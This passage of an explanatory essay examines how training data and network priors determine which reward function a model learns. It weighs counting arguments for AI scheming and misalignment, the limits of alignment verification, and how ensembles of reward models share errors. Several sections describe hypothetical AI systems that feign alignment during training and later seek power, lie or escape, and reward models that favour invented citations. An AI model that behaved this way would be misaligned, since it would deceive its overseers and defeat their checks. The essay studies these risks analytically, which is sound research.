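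Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks that sort images into ten categories, with parameters that could only be +1 or −1. Even the smallest network had 75,958 parameters, too many to try every setting, so they sampled settings with a random walk that steers away from levels of accuracy it has already visited often. They used the samples to estimate how many of the settings that fit the training images reach each level of accuracy on new images. The table shows the results for their basic network on handwritten digits.

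| Training images | Typical random setting that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

A uniform prior over functions would give 10% in every row, since there are ten categories. With 30 images, the network's prior adds about 18 points to this and gradient descent adds another 30. With 600 images, the prior adds 65 points and gradient descent only 13.5. But for a deeper network, gradient descent's contribution rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 digits.

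Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model theorists often use in place of a full network. It proves that the hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width. Random draws are therefore a useful guide to what training will find, but not a reliable one, especially when there is little data.

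### Trained networks and larger models

Nobody can draw large language models at random often enough to see the same function twice, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained model. They move its parameters in a random direction and measure how far the parameters can move before the outputs change noticeably. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the *local volume*, the size of the surrounding region in which the model behaves almost identically. They then calculate the chance that randomly drawn parameters would land in that region.

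For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, the chance is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 12 zeros for every parameter. The cut-off for "almost identically" was an average difference of 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) between the model's next-word probabilities and the original ones. Such a small figure is unsurprising because it is the chance of hitting one particular model almost exactly, not the chance that training produces a model like this.

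Comparisons between models are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, one of which they also trained to do badly on a separate set of images while still fitting the training data. This "poisoned" copy had a smaller local volume, even when they measured it only on training images, where the two copies behaved alike. They hope such estimates will eventually help find hidden unwanted behaviour in models. But the simplest version of their method can give estimates that are too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and they don't know how close their improved version comes to the true values.

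*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) studies Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and treats volume as a code length. A region that takes up one eighth of the space of parameter settings needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits to specify, and a smaller region needs more. The paper's main measure, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how quickly the region of settings within a permitted increase in the model's error shrinks as that increase gets smaller. Halving the permitted increase adds about λ bits to the code length, so a higher λ means a more complex model.

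Urdshals and colleagues checked their estimates of λ by rounding the parameters more and more coarsely until the error rose by a set amount. Versions of a model with a higher λ needed finer rounding, and the relation was nearly linear over much of training. This suggests that the estimates capture something real at that scale, though they are sensitive to the method's settings. The estimates describe how complex one trained model is and don't compare the probabilities of two rules that fit the same record.

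*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers have also found simplicity bias in transformers, the type of network in most language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent experiments with rules like the odd-number rule. The transformers' bias was so extreme that the experimenters could construct data sets with errors that kept the transformers from learning the rule. Other researchers have designed networks that favour complex functions, so a preference for simplicity is common but not inevitable.

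### Favoured functions and intended ones

A network can even have a uniform prior. In *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, Pointing (2024) studied networks that run on quantum circuits. The networks took three yes/no inputs, so the candidates were the same 256 functions as in the running example. With the most direct way of encoding the inputs, a network able to compute all 256 functions weighted them equally. With another encoding, the network gave more weight to simple functions but couldn't compute the odd-number rule at all. A third encoding gave more weight to functions that assign nearly all profiles the same label, and also to the odd-number rule.

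The encoding of the inputs matters in ordinary networks as well. In the three-parameter network, suppose a citation enters as 3 instead of 1, while accuracy still enters as 1. Something like this could happen if a citation leaves several visible marks in the text, such as a name, a title and a date, while accuracy leaves none. The record is the same as before, but the probabilities are now quite different:

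| Candidate | Both inputs equally large | Citation input three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Good if accurate | 31% | 9% |
| Good if it cites a source | 31% | 60% |
| Good if accurate or sourced (OR) | 27% | 27% |
| Good if accurate and sourced (AND) | 10% | 4% |

The network now gives the Sydney reply, with its invented citation, an 87% chance of being good and the Canberra reply 36%. The rules "good if accurate" and "good if it cites a source" are equally short, but far fewer settings of this network produce the accuracy rule. If raters make mistakes 10% of the time, one approval of an accurate reply without a source would make the accuracy rule only about 1.4 times as likely as the source rule.

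Real training sets can favour the wrong function in a similar way. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained some networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and others on 1% of those images. Both kinds fit the small set, but the networks trained on all the images are far better at reading new digits. These better networks occupy much smaller regions of the parameter settings that fit the small set, so training on that set alone practically never finds them. Adding data shrinks the regions around both kinds of network, but those around the poorer networks shrink faster.

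*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to difficult problems. If engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a trivial rule that seems to solve it probably relies on a superficial feature that will fail elsewhere. The paper uses a small network to detect such shortcuts. Inferring what people want from an assistant may well be a problem of this kind, in which case a preference for simple functions would favour the wrong candidates.

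These experiments also tested networks that label inputs rather than systems that pursue goals. They apply most directly to reward models, which compute a function from replies to scores. But developers usually build a reward model from a language model trained on a great deal of text, so its starting weights are not random. Mingard and colleagues expect that biases from the training process, beyond the initial preference for simplicity, explain much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

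In a system that acts, the network computes a function from situations to actions. A prior over such functions assigns more probability to some behaviours than to others, but even opposite rewards can fit the same behaviour. To get from a prior over behaviour to a prior over goals, an observer needs a further assumption about how the two are connected. The need for this assumption is one reason people disagree about whether counting possible goals can show that an AI system is likely to be misaligned.

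## Arguments from the count to misalignment

An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Many goals fit any record of behaviour, and most of them are not the intended one. Arguing from this that a trained system is probably misaligned requires different premises than arguing, more modestly, that nobody can prove it aligned.

### One safe function among many

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, takes the double exponential at face value. The argument concerns a system that reads m yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no output:

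1. The system can compute any of the 2^(2^m) Boolean functions of its inputs.
2. Only one of these functions is perfectly safe.
3. The safe share is therefore 1 / 2^(2^m), or 2^(−2^m).

Yao calculates that the safe share of output patterns is 2^(−2^m), which is 1 in 256 for three inputs and about 1 in 10^308 for ten. Yao offers this result as one of several proofs that machine learning cannot produce safe AI. The arithmetic is right if m is the number of yes/no inputs. But elsewhere Yao defines m as the number of situations in which the system can produce any pattern of outputs, which gives only 2^m patterns and a safe share of 2^(−m).

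The second premise is much too strong. Safety usually rules out some outputs in some situations and leaves the rest open. Suppose the assistant uses a draft's profile to decide whether to send the draft, and the only harm comes from sending false replies with citations. A safe assistant must withhold drafts with profiles 011 and 001 but can send or withhold drafts with the other six. That makes 2^6 = 64 of the 256 policies safe, or one in four. In general, if safety fixes the output in s situations, the share of policies that are safe is 2^(−s).

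| Situations with only one safe output, out of 1,024 | Safe share |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 in 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 102 | 1 in 5 × 10^30 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 |

This correction doesn't always help. If 1% of situations are dangerous regardless of how many there are, twenty inputs give about 10,486 dangerous situations and a safe share of 2^(−10,486). Tolerating a few mistakes also makes little difference. If all 1,024 situations have only one safe output and we accept errors in ten of them, the share rises from about 10^−308 to about 10^−285.

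The larger problem is that a small share of functions implies a small chance of getting one only if every function is equally likely. Yao's own example of a uniquely safe function always outputs 0. With two inputs, this function would have a probability of 1 in 16 if all functions were equally likely, but more than a quarter of random settings of the three-parameter network described earlier produce it. A single rule such as "never send a false reply" also fixes the output in half of all situations, so the number of dangerous situations can greatly overstate how much a system has to learn.

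Training changes the odds further. If the record has error-free judgements of t of the s dangerous situations, the safe share of the remaining candidates is 2^(−(s − t)), even with equal weights. This share depends only on s − t, the number of dangerous situations the record left out.

Yao also reports a simulation in which 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies had less than a 1% probability of causing harm. That is about 1 policy in 269, so anyone who could measure the harm would need to try only a few hundred random policies to find one, although Yao calls such policies extremely rare.

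A related theorem states that robustly safe networks take up no volume among the possible parameter settings. The proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change can make any such network unsafe. That can be true of a network exactly at the edge of the required safety margin, but Yao assumes the margin varies continuously with the parameters, so a network well inside the edge stays safe under every sufficiently small change. If one such network exists, a region of safe networks with nonzero volume surrounds it.

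### Rivals that fit the same data

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan bases his argument on an infinite number of functions. He compares "tell humans the truth" with a rival that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies. Both fit all the evidence from before that date. The rival has the same structure as Goodman's "grue", with honesty in place of colour. The date has passed, but the same argument can be made with a date in 2030.

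In premises, the argument runs:

1. All evidence about a system comes from finitely many situations.
2. For every aligned function that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned ones fit it too.
3. No finite evidence of this kind can therefore prove that the system is aligned.
4. Safety tests therefore cannot give us reliable grounds to expect that it will stay aligned.

Step 3 follows, and a single misaligned rival would be enough for it. Step 4 does not follow, because a prediction can be reliable without being certain. It would follow if the misaligned rivals always kept a large share of the probability, but their number alone doesn't show that. Arvan notes that infinitely many aligned goals also fit the data. One example is "tell the truth, and from 2030 cite two sources instead of one". With infinitely many functions on each side, counting gives no ratio. Nor can infinitely many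 rivals all have the same probability above zero, because the sum would exceed 1. Some must be much less probable than others, and the total probability of the misaligned rivals can be as small as we like.

For example, suppose we give 50% to a system that is always honest and 10% to one that is honest until it has power. The other 40% goes to infinitely many systems that each start lying on a particular day. The system that starts on day k gets a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of that 40%, and these shares add up to 1. Honest behaviour then changes the probabilities as follows:

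| Honest days observed | Always honest | Lies from some later day | Lies once it has power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 9 | 78.1% | 6.3% | 15.6% |
| 99 | 82.8% | 0.7% | 16.6% |
| 999 | 83.3% | 0.07% | 16.7% |

After 999 days, infinitely many of the dated rivals still fit, but together they have less than a tenth of a percent of the probability. The single rival that waits for power has become more probable. It predicts the same behaviour as honesty while the system has no power, so the odds between the two stay at 5 to 1 however long we watch. The danger comes from how much probability we give to rivals that our tests cannot distinguish from honesty, not from how many rivals there are.

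Arvan is right that no safety test has given a language model real power over humanity. The article extends the point to research on a model's internal workings, which also covers only a small part of what the model might do.

Arvan proposes that we treat AI systems as we treat people, using policing, military force and social practices to deter misbehaviour. But expecting deterrence to work also requires extrapolating from finite evidence, since "respond to deterrence until 2030" fits the same data as "respond to deterrence". If we can rely on a probable prediction about deterrence, we need some further reason not to rely on one about training.

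### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses a more specific worry. A *schemer* is a system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training rewards results. Several kinds of system would score well:

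| Kind of system | What it has to value |
|---|---|
| One that wants what its developers reward | Gold coins during the episode |
| One with a close substitute for that goal | Something that nearly always goes with collecting coins |
| One that wants reward itself | Reward during the episode |
| A schemer | Almost anything long-term, such as paperclips, staples or happiness |

The counting argument then goes:

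1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to perform well.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals, because playing along in training helps with nearly any long-term goal.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers perform well.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

The second premise assumes that scheming works. Carlsmith has doubts about this because training might keep changing a system's goals even while the system cooperates, and because the chance of gaining power might be too small or too distant to be worth the effort.

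The step from 3 to 4 depends on how we divide the probability. Suppose a complete record settles all eight profiles in the running example. An assistant that openly pursues its goal can then have only one reward. A scheming assistant, which gives approved answers only until it has power, can have any of the 254 rewards that favour some replies over others. If we give equal weight to each combination of strategy and reward, the probability of scheming is 254/255, or 99.6%. If we first divide the weight equally between the two strategies, it is 50%. With ten features, the first method makes scheming practically certain, while the second still gives 50%.

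Carlsmith makes the same point with Bob, who is choosing a restaurant in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we give each restaurant equal weight, there is a 91% chance that he picks Chinese over Mexican. But if Bob prefers one cuisine, the number of restaurants is much weaker evidence of which he will pick. Training might likewise favour or disfavour schemers as a class.

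For this reason Carlsmith relies on a "hazy counting argument" instead of the strict one above. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids it. The number of goals that lead to a behavior still matters somewhat. Carlsmith would worry less about a model that performs well so that its developers get a raise, since only one peculiar goal leads there. He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled.

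Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, based on this and other arguments. The estimate is for a model somewhat above human level that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

Counting arguments can also go wrong by ignoring how strongly training selects. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet people build cars. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. (The ratio is invented.)

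Training helps only if it favours non-schemers over schemers. When both kinds of system give the same answers, rewarding those answers again rules out neither. Carlsmith suggests that schemers may perform slightly worse because they must spend effort on planning and on looking for chances to escape, which would give training a difference to act on. Training can also correct bad goals before a system understands enough about its situation to hide them.

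### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that this style of reasoning would have led us badly wrong about neural networks in general. A network *overfits* when it matches its training examples but does poorly on new ones. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, offer a parody:

1. To do well on new cases, a network has to compute a fairly specific function.
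2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new cases.
3. In this sense, more overfitting networks than successful ones fit the training data.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a network that overfits.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of functions that fit all the examples is

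19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of the functions that fit the training problems gets more than half of the remaining problems right. If training picked uniformly at random from these functions, the network would almost certainly not have learned to add, but it did learn.

Networks can also compute the bad functions, as the poisoned image classifier described earlier did. Belrose and Pope describe another experiment, in which ordinary training passed near many settings that fit the training data but had under 53% accuracy on new cases, where guessing would give 50%. Training ended at a setting with 98.5% accuracy.

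Belrose and Pope trace the mistake in both arguments to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for coins and dice because people design them to behave that way. Elsewhere it can give contradictory probabilities. One example they mention is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The chance that a cube's side is at most 1 cm is 1/2 if all lengths are equally probable, but 1/8 if all volumes are.

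The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed repairing the principle of indifference by applying it only to the more fundamental of two quantities, the one that explains the other. If goals explain a system's behaviour, we could then treat goals as equally probable without doing the same for behaviours. That could rescue the argument for scheming but not the one for overfitting.

Belrose and Pope reply that a network probably has no separate slot for a goal. A slot that works with any goal takes a lot of resources, and networks usually do better when developers train them as a whole for a task. Even an explicit internal objective may not describe the system's behavior. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff clean the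 operating room forever and never operate. That plan would get the best rating because of a flaw in the classifier, not because it was a clever way to avoid lawsuits.

Belrose and Pope think that to say a system has a goal is just to summarise its behaviour. They compare the search for a hidden goal to a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but flies are also small black dots, so it is unclear whether the frog is aiming at flies or at dots. Belrose and Pope think there may be no exact answer, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

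This doesn't remove the uncertainty about behaviour. A frog among black dots that are not flies will either snap at them or not. An assistant choosing between the Canberra reply and the Sydney reply has to send one of them, whether or not it has an inner goal.

### Replies to the overfitting objection

One reply is that the parody counts functions when it should count programs or settings of a network's parameters. Among programs of a given length, more compute a simple function than a complex one, because a short program leaves more of that length free to hold anything.

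In the addition problem, memorising the 992 answers takes about 14,173 bits, which leaves 5,827 bits free in a program of 20,000 bits. If a program for addition takes 500 bits, it leaves 19,500 free, so about 2^13,673 times as many 20,000-bit programs add as memorise. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that the network will learn to add, and the parody doesn't refute an argument that counts them.

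In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. The list of all possible goals is much longer than the list containing only "helpfulness". Equivalently, a program that leaves its goal to chance is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness.

Whether this favours schemers depends on two lengths. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and c the number needed for the plan to play along in training. If almost any goal will do for a schemer, and the programs are otherwise alike, scheming programs outnumber honest ones by

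2^(g − c) to 1

With g = 50 and c = 30, scheming programs outnumber honest ones by about a million to one, and swapping the two values reverses the ratio.

Nobody has measured these lengths. Carlsmith suggests that g may be small, because schemers and non-schemers alike need detailed concepts of things like honesty and human values, and an honest system only has to point to a concept it already has. Byrnes thinks c is small, because the argument is about systems that can already plan and deceive. He adds that deception takes extra computation, which counts against schemers if training favours fast programs as well as short ones. Researchers have found a simplicity bias in small networks, but this doesn't settle the matter because they did not compare schemers with honest systems.

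The other reply is that it was reasonable to give overfitting a high probability before anyone had checked. Belrose and Pope note that many people expected it of networks with more parameters than examples until results in deep learning showed otherwise. Comparable direct evidence against scheming may not exist yet. Success on new cases does not rule it out, because a schemer would also do well on them for as long as playing along served its plan.

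If we know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, it seems right to give each of them a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Anyone who rejects the principle of indifference altogether still has to explain why that is sensible but spreading probability evenly over goals is not.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges on its own at 0.1% or less. Their objection to counting can't support so low a figure by itself, because it removes a reason to expect schemers without giving a reason to expect none. They also need their further claims about training. One is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. If that is right, it is evidence against scheming whether or not one accepts the principle of indifference.

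### What a certificate of alignment would need

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, leaves probabilities aside and asks whether any procedure could certify that a system is aligned. A full certificate would need three properties. *Soundness* means that no misaligned system passes. *Generality* means that the certificate covers every possible input and that every aligned system passes. *Tractability* means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Any two are possible together:

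| Properties | Procedure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and generality | Check every region of the network's input space | The time can grow exponentially |
| Soundness and tractability | Check a limited range of inputs | Other inputs remain unchecked |
| Generality and tractability | Score the system with a reward model | A misaligned system can score well |

The best-supported obstacle to having all three is computational. For a common type of neural network, deciding whether a simple property holds for every input is NP-complete, so no fast method exists unless a very large class of apparently hard problems is easy. For systems that can run any program, no method works in every case. Yao shows that checking a system for unsafe outputs can be as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for all 2^m inputs. These are worst cases, and particular systems can be easy to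 check. For example, if the last step of a program blocks every reply without a source, we can be sure that it never sends an unsourced reply.

A second obstacle in Agarwal's argument is that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, so another system could behave identically on all of them and differently elsewhere. This seriously limits testing, but it doesn't apply to every procedure. Agarwal's own example of a real guarantee is a proof that a sorting program correctly sorts every possible list. The proof is finite but covers infinitely many lists because it uses the program's construction, not just its outputs.

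The third obstacle is about a network's internals. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the internal activity but leaves every output the same. Agarwal assumes that two systems can give the same output for every possible input and still differ in alignment. He argues that a sound procedure has to treat two such systems alike, so it must be wrong about one of them.

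That assumption is hard to accept. Elsewhere Agarwal requires alignment to depend only on what a system computes, so two systems that match on every input must be equally aligned. Much of the supporting evidence also concerns systems that matched only in training. For example, an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level and one that goes for the coin behave alike until somebody moves the coin. Two systems that match on every input would never behave differently in this way. Their internals could still matter if "alignment" includes having the right motives, or if later training would change the two systems differently.

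The third obstacle disappears without the assumption, but the computational obstacle alone rules out a certificate with all three properties. Weaker assurances remain possible, and Agarwal recommends combining checks over a limited range of inputs, statistical tests and studies of a system's internals, while stating clearly what each leaves out.

If a system passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases. Yao argues that powerful systems must fail less than once in a billion decisions. Confirming that with the same confidence would take about three billion tests, which a system could finish in 35 days if it made 1,000 decisions a second, as Yao imagines. Judging all the results would be harder. It would be harder still to make the tests resemble the cases that matter, because a system that lies only once it has power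 would pass every test in which it has none.

### Proof, probability and the choice of prior

Yao and Arvan treat the lack of a guarantee as decisive, so for them one rival reward function that fits the record is enough, however improbable it is. Carlsmith asks how probable misalignment is, as do Belrose and Pope, so their conclusions depend almost entirely on the prior.

Their estimates of 25% and 0.1% cover slightly different situations, but they show roughly how large the disagreement is. The odds of scheming are 1 to 3 under the first estimate and 1 to 999 under the second, a difference of a factor of 333, or about 8.4 bits. Eight or nine yes/no answers could in principle supply that much information, but only if a schemer and an honest system would answer differently.

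## Choosing further observations, and knowing when to stop

A new observation helps only where the remaining candidates predict different answers. An observer who can choose what to ask next can look for such a case in three steps:

1. List the realisable profiles that are absent from the record.
2. For each one, add up the weight of the candidates that call it good.
3. Ask about the profile where this total is closest to half, update the weights, and repeat.

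In the record where accuracy and sources always coincide, four candidates remain, and the two missing profiles are accurate without a source and inaccurate with one. If the candidates have equal weights, each missing profile splits them two against two, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. If raters approve the accurate reply without a source and reject the inaccurate reply with one, only "good if accurate" remains. Each of the other three pairs of answers also leaves one candidate.

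With unequal weights, the order of the questions can matter. For example, the small network that received citations as an input of 3 gave the accurate reply without a source a 36% chance of being good, and the false reply with a source an 87% chance. Asking about the accurate reply yields more information on average, 0.94 bits compared with 0.56, because its chance is closer to even. If the raters reject the accurate reply, the weight on the source rule rises from 60% to 94%.

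The observer can often cover several profiles with one question. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) does this by grouping situations that every candidate treats alike. For example, if all the candidates ignore politeness, a blunt reply and its polite version belong in the same group, so eight profiles become four groups.

If the reward is unrestricted, there are no such groups, so the observer still needs a judgement of each of the 2^n profiles, whatever their order.

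### Teaching dimension

A teacher who knows the right reward can choose examples better than an observer can. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples such a teacher needs. A candidate's *teaching set* is the smallest set of examples that singles it out. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) describes this set as a shortest "proof" of which function the candidate is. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the size of this set for the member that needs the most examples.

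Take the conjunctions, the rewards that consist of a list of requirements. To teach "good if accurate", the teacher can show that 111 and 100 are both good. This rules out any requirement about politeness or sources, because the two replies differ on both. One rejected inaccurate reply then rules out "always good". The same reasoning gives the number for every conjunction:

| Reward | Examples needed, n = 3 | Examples needed, n = 10 |
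|---|---|---|
| Always good | 2 | 2 |
| One requirement | 3 | 3 |
| Two requirements | 4 | 4 |
| A requirement for every feature | 4 | 11 |
| Always bad | 8 | 1,024 |
| Average over the class | 3.9 | 8.7 |

"Always bad" needs 2^n examples because, for every profile, some conjunction accepts only that profile, so the teacher has to show that each one is rejected. This single reward raises the teaching dimension to 2^n, although the average number of examples needed is below nine for ten features. Lee, Servedio and Wan, in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, note that the worst case is exponential for many interesting classes and study the average instead. For weighted sums with a cut-off, the average is about 2n, as given earlier. If rewards are unrestricted, every reward needs all 2^n examples.

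The teaching dimension is also a lower limit on how many judgements an observer must ask for in the worst case, because the questions and answers that leave a single candidate are together a set of examples that singles it out. Alanazi and colleagues use this limit to show that their method of questioning people about conditional preferences is close to the best possible.

An observer may need many more questions than a teacher needs examples. If exactly one of the eight profiles is good, a teacher can simply show it, while an observer might ask about seven profiles and hear "bad" each time before knowing that the eighth is good. With ten features there are 1,024 profiles, so the teacher still needs one example but the observer might need 1,023 questions.

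### Mistaken answers and changing preferences

Efficient questioning is sensitive to mistakes because each question depends on the earlier answers. Suppose an observer has a full ranking of eight profiles and needs to find how many are good. The top six are good, but when the observer asks about the fourth, the rater mistakenly says "bad". The observer then asks about the second and third profiles, which the rater correctly calls good, and concludes that only the top three are good. The answers are consistent with each other, so the record doesn't reveal the mistake. Asking about the fourth profile again, or about the fifth or sixth, would have exposed it.

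*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) found that methods that eliminate candidate reward functions after each answer are highly vulnerable to false answers unless designed to handle them. Lowering a candidate's weight is safer than deleting it because later answers can restore the weight, but each noisy answer then carries less information.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested how well methods for choosing questions work when people's preferences don't fit the methods' assumptions. One of their examples is deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. In an earlier study of such decisions, participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days. Many weighted the patients' features differently from one day to the next, and on some repeated comparisons participants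 departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time.

Keswani and colleagues simulated people with between 3 and 15 features to weigh, asked each one between 5 and 50 questions, and checked the learned preferences on 1,000 new comparisons. They compared random questions with two ways of choosing them. One picks the comparison closest to a tie under the current best guess. The other is Bayesian, meaning that it keeps probabilities over possible preferences, and picks the comparison with the most expected information. Both methods assume stable preferences, the right class of rewards and limited noise. The simulations broke these assumptions one at a time:

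| Assumption | How the simulated people broke it | Chosen questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are stable | Their weights changed once, partway through | With 5 features, the Bayesian method often recovered and pulled ahead. With 10 features and a late change, both methods did about as well or worse |
| The class is right | They used if-then rules, interactions or features the learner didn't have | Better when the mismatch was small, about equal when it was large |
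| Noise is limited | They made more errors on close calls | The Bayesian method stayed ahead even with a lot of noise |
| Noise is limited | Their weights varied from question to question | About equal at almost every level of noise |

The two kinds of noise have such different effects because errors on close calls don't change the underlying weights, so further answers are still evidence of the same preference. When the weights themselves vary, the answers don't reflect a fixed preference. A change of mind does the most damage because the chosen questions depend on earlier answers that no longer apply, while random questions don't depend on earlier answers.

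Nobody in these simulations deliberated about a real patient, but the results show that careful questioning can't make up for assuming the wrong class of rewards. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving early answers less weight and allowing interactions from the start, though an observer has to suspect the problem first.

### Disagreement between reward models

Nobody can list all the reward functions that a large neural network could compute, let alone add up their weights. Developers can instead train several reward models on the same data and look for new replies that the models score differently. The set of models, or *ensemble*, stands in for the list of candidates.

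Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much ten reward models disagreed, using about 50,000 pairs of replies. They first trained one model, based on Google's Gemma-2B. Then they froze its main network and trained ten separate "heads" on top, each of which turns the network's internal representation of a reply into a score. On four sets of test questions, the variance of the ten scores for the same preferred reply averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2 points. A 2-point gap between two replies corresponds to an 88% preference for the higher-scoring one.

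If the heads had differed only by a constant, each would have given the same gap between the preferred reply and the rejected one. But the gaps also varied substantially. We still can't tell from this how often the heads picked different replies, since heads can agree on which reply is better and disagree about how much better it is.

Banerjee and colleagues trained a language model on the heads' average score, but made the training more cautious by penalising changes more heavily for replies on which the heads disagreed. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with this penalty and 80 with the usual one. Under the usual penalty, 29% of the copies scored worse than the original model, compared with 5% under the new one. Average scores were about the same. They used a larger reward model to measure quality, so the test shows better agreement with that model, which may have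 errors of its own.

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If every model gives the Sydney reply 8 points, the reply may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and each model adds 5 for the citation. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is anything the observer can calculate from them, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two.

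Shared errors also make an ensemble worth less than its size. If J models have equally large errors with average correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were worth only about 1.5. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Ten models with the same correlation would be worth 1.7, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.8.

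Reward models often make the same errors because they are built on the same base model. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, all ten heads take the same frozen representation as input, so none of them can tell an invented citation from a real one if the representation doesn't distinguish the two. Separately trained reward models that start from the same pretrained language model have a milder version of this problem.

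Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as such an ensemble grows, a language model trained on its average reward approaches one trained on the average of infinitely many such reward models. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If each model has an independent error of 2 points, averaging 100 of them reduces the error to 0.2. But if they all also add 3 points for any citation, the average still adds 3 points. This explains mathematically what Eisenstein and colleagues had seen when every model in a group gave high scores to the same bad replies.

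Averaging judges' scores helps a little in practice. On school mathematics problems with answers that a program could check, Afrin and Shihab had judges choose among 32 attempts by a small language model. Averaging five judges' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using one judge. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average at choosing correct attempts.

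Disagreement between models has worked less well for choosing what to ask next. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving, in 2022, used it to choose training examples for language reward models and did no better than by choosing at random. The models' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their actual errors. An observer should therefore also check some replies on which all the models agree, preferably against a different kind of evidence. Such evidence is hard to get for open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families and found that the models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

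### Keeping the whole feasible set

An ensemble is a sample of candidate reward functions, but when the reward is a weighted sum, an observer can sometimes keep all the candidates. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this using Ng and Russell's result that each observed best action puts a straight boundary through the space of possible weights, with the acceptable weights on one side. The weights on the acceptable side of every boundary form the *feasible set*.

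Boundaries like these would exclude the right reward if a person sometimes acted badly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allow for this by stating in advance the most that each person might fall short of the best possible behaviour. A reward stays in the set if, under that reward, nobody falls short by more than the stated amount.

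As a small example, let the weights on accuracy and sources be zero or more and add up to 1, and write s for the weight on sources. One editor picks an accurate reply without a source over a false reply with one. The observer declares that this editor's choices fall short of the best available reward by at most 0.2. If sources weigh more than accuracy, the choice falls short by s − (1 − s), so s can be at most 0.6. A second, less reliable editor makes the opposite choice, with a declared limit of 0.5, so s must be at least 0.25. The feasible set runs from 0.25 to 0.6.

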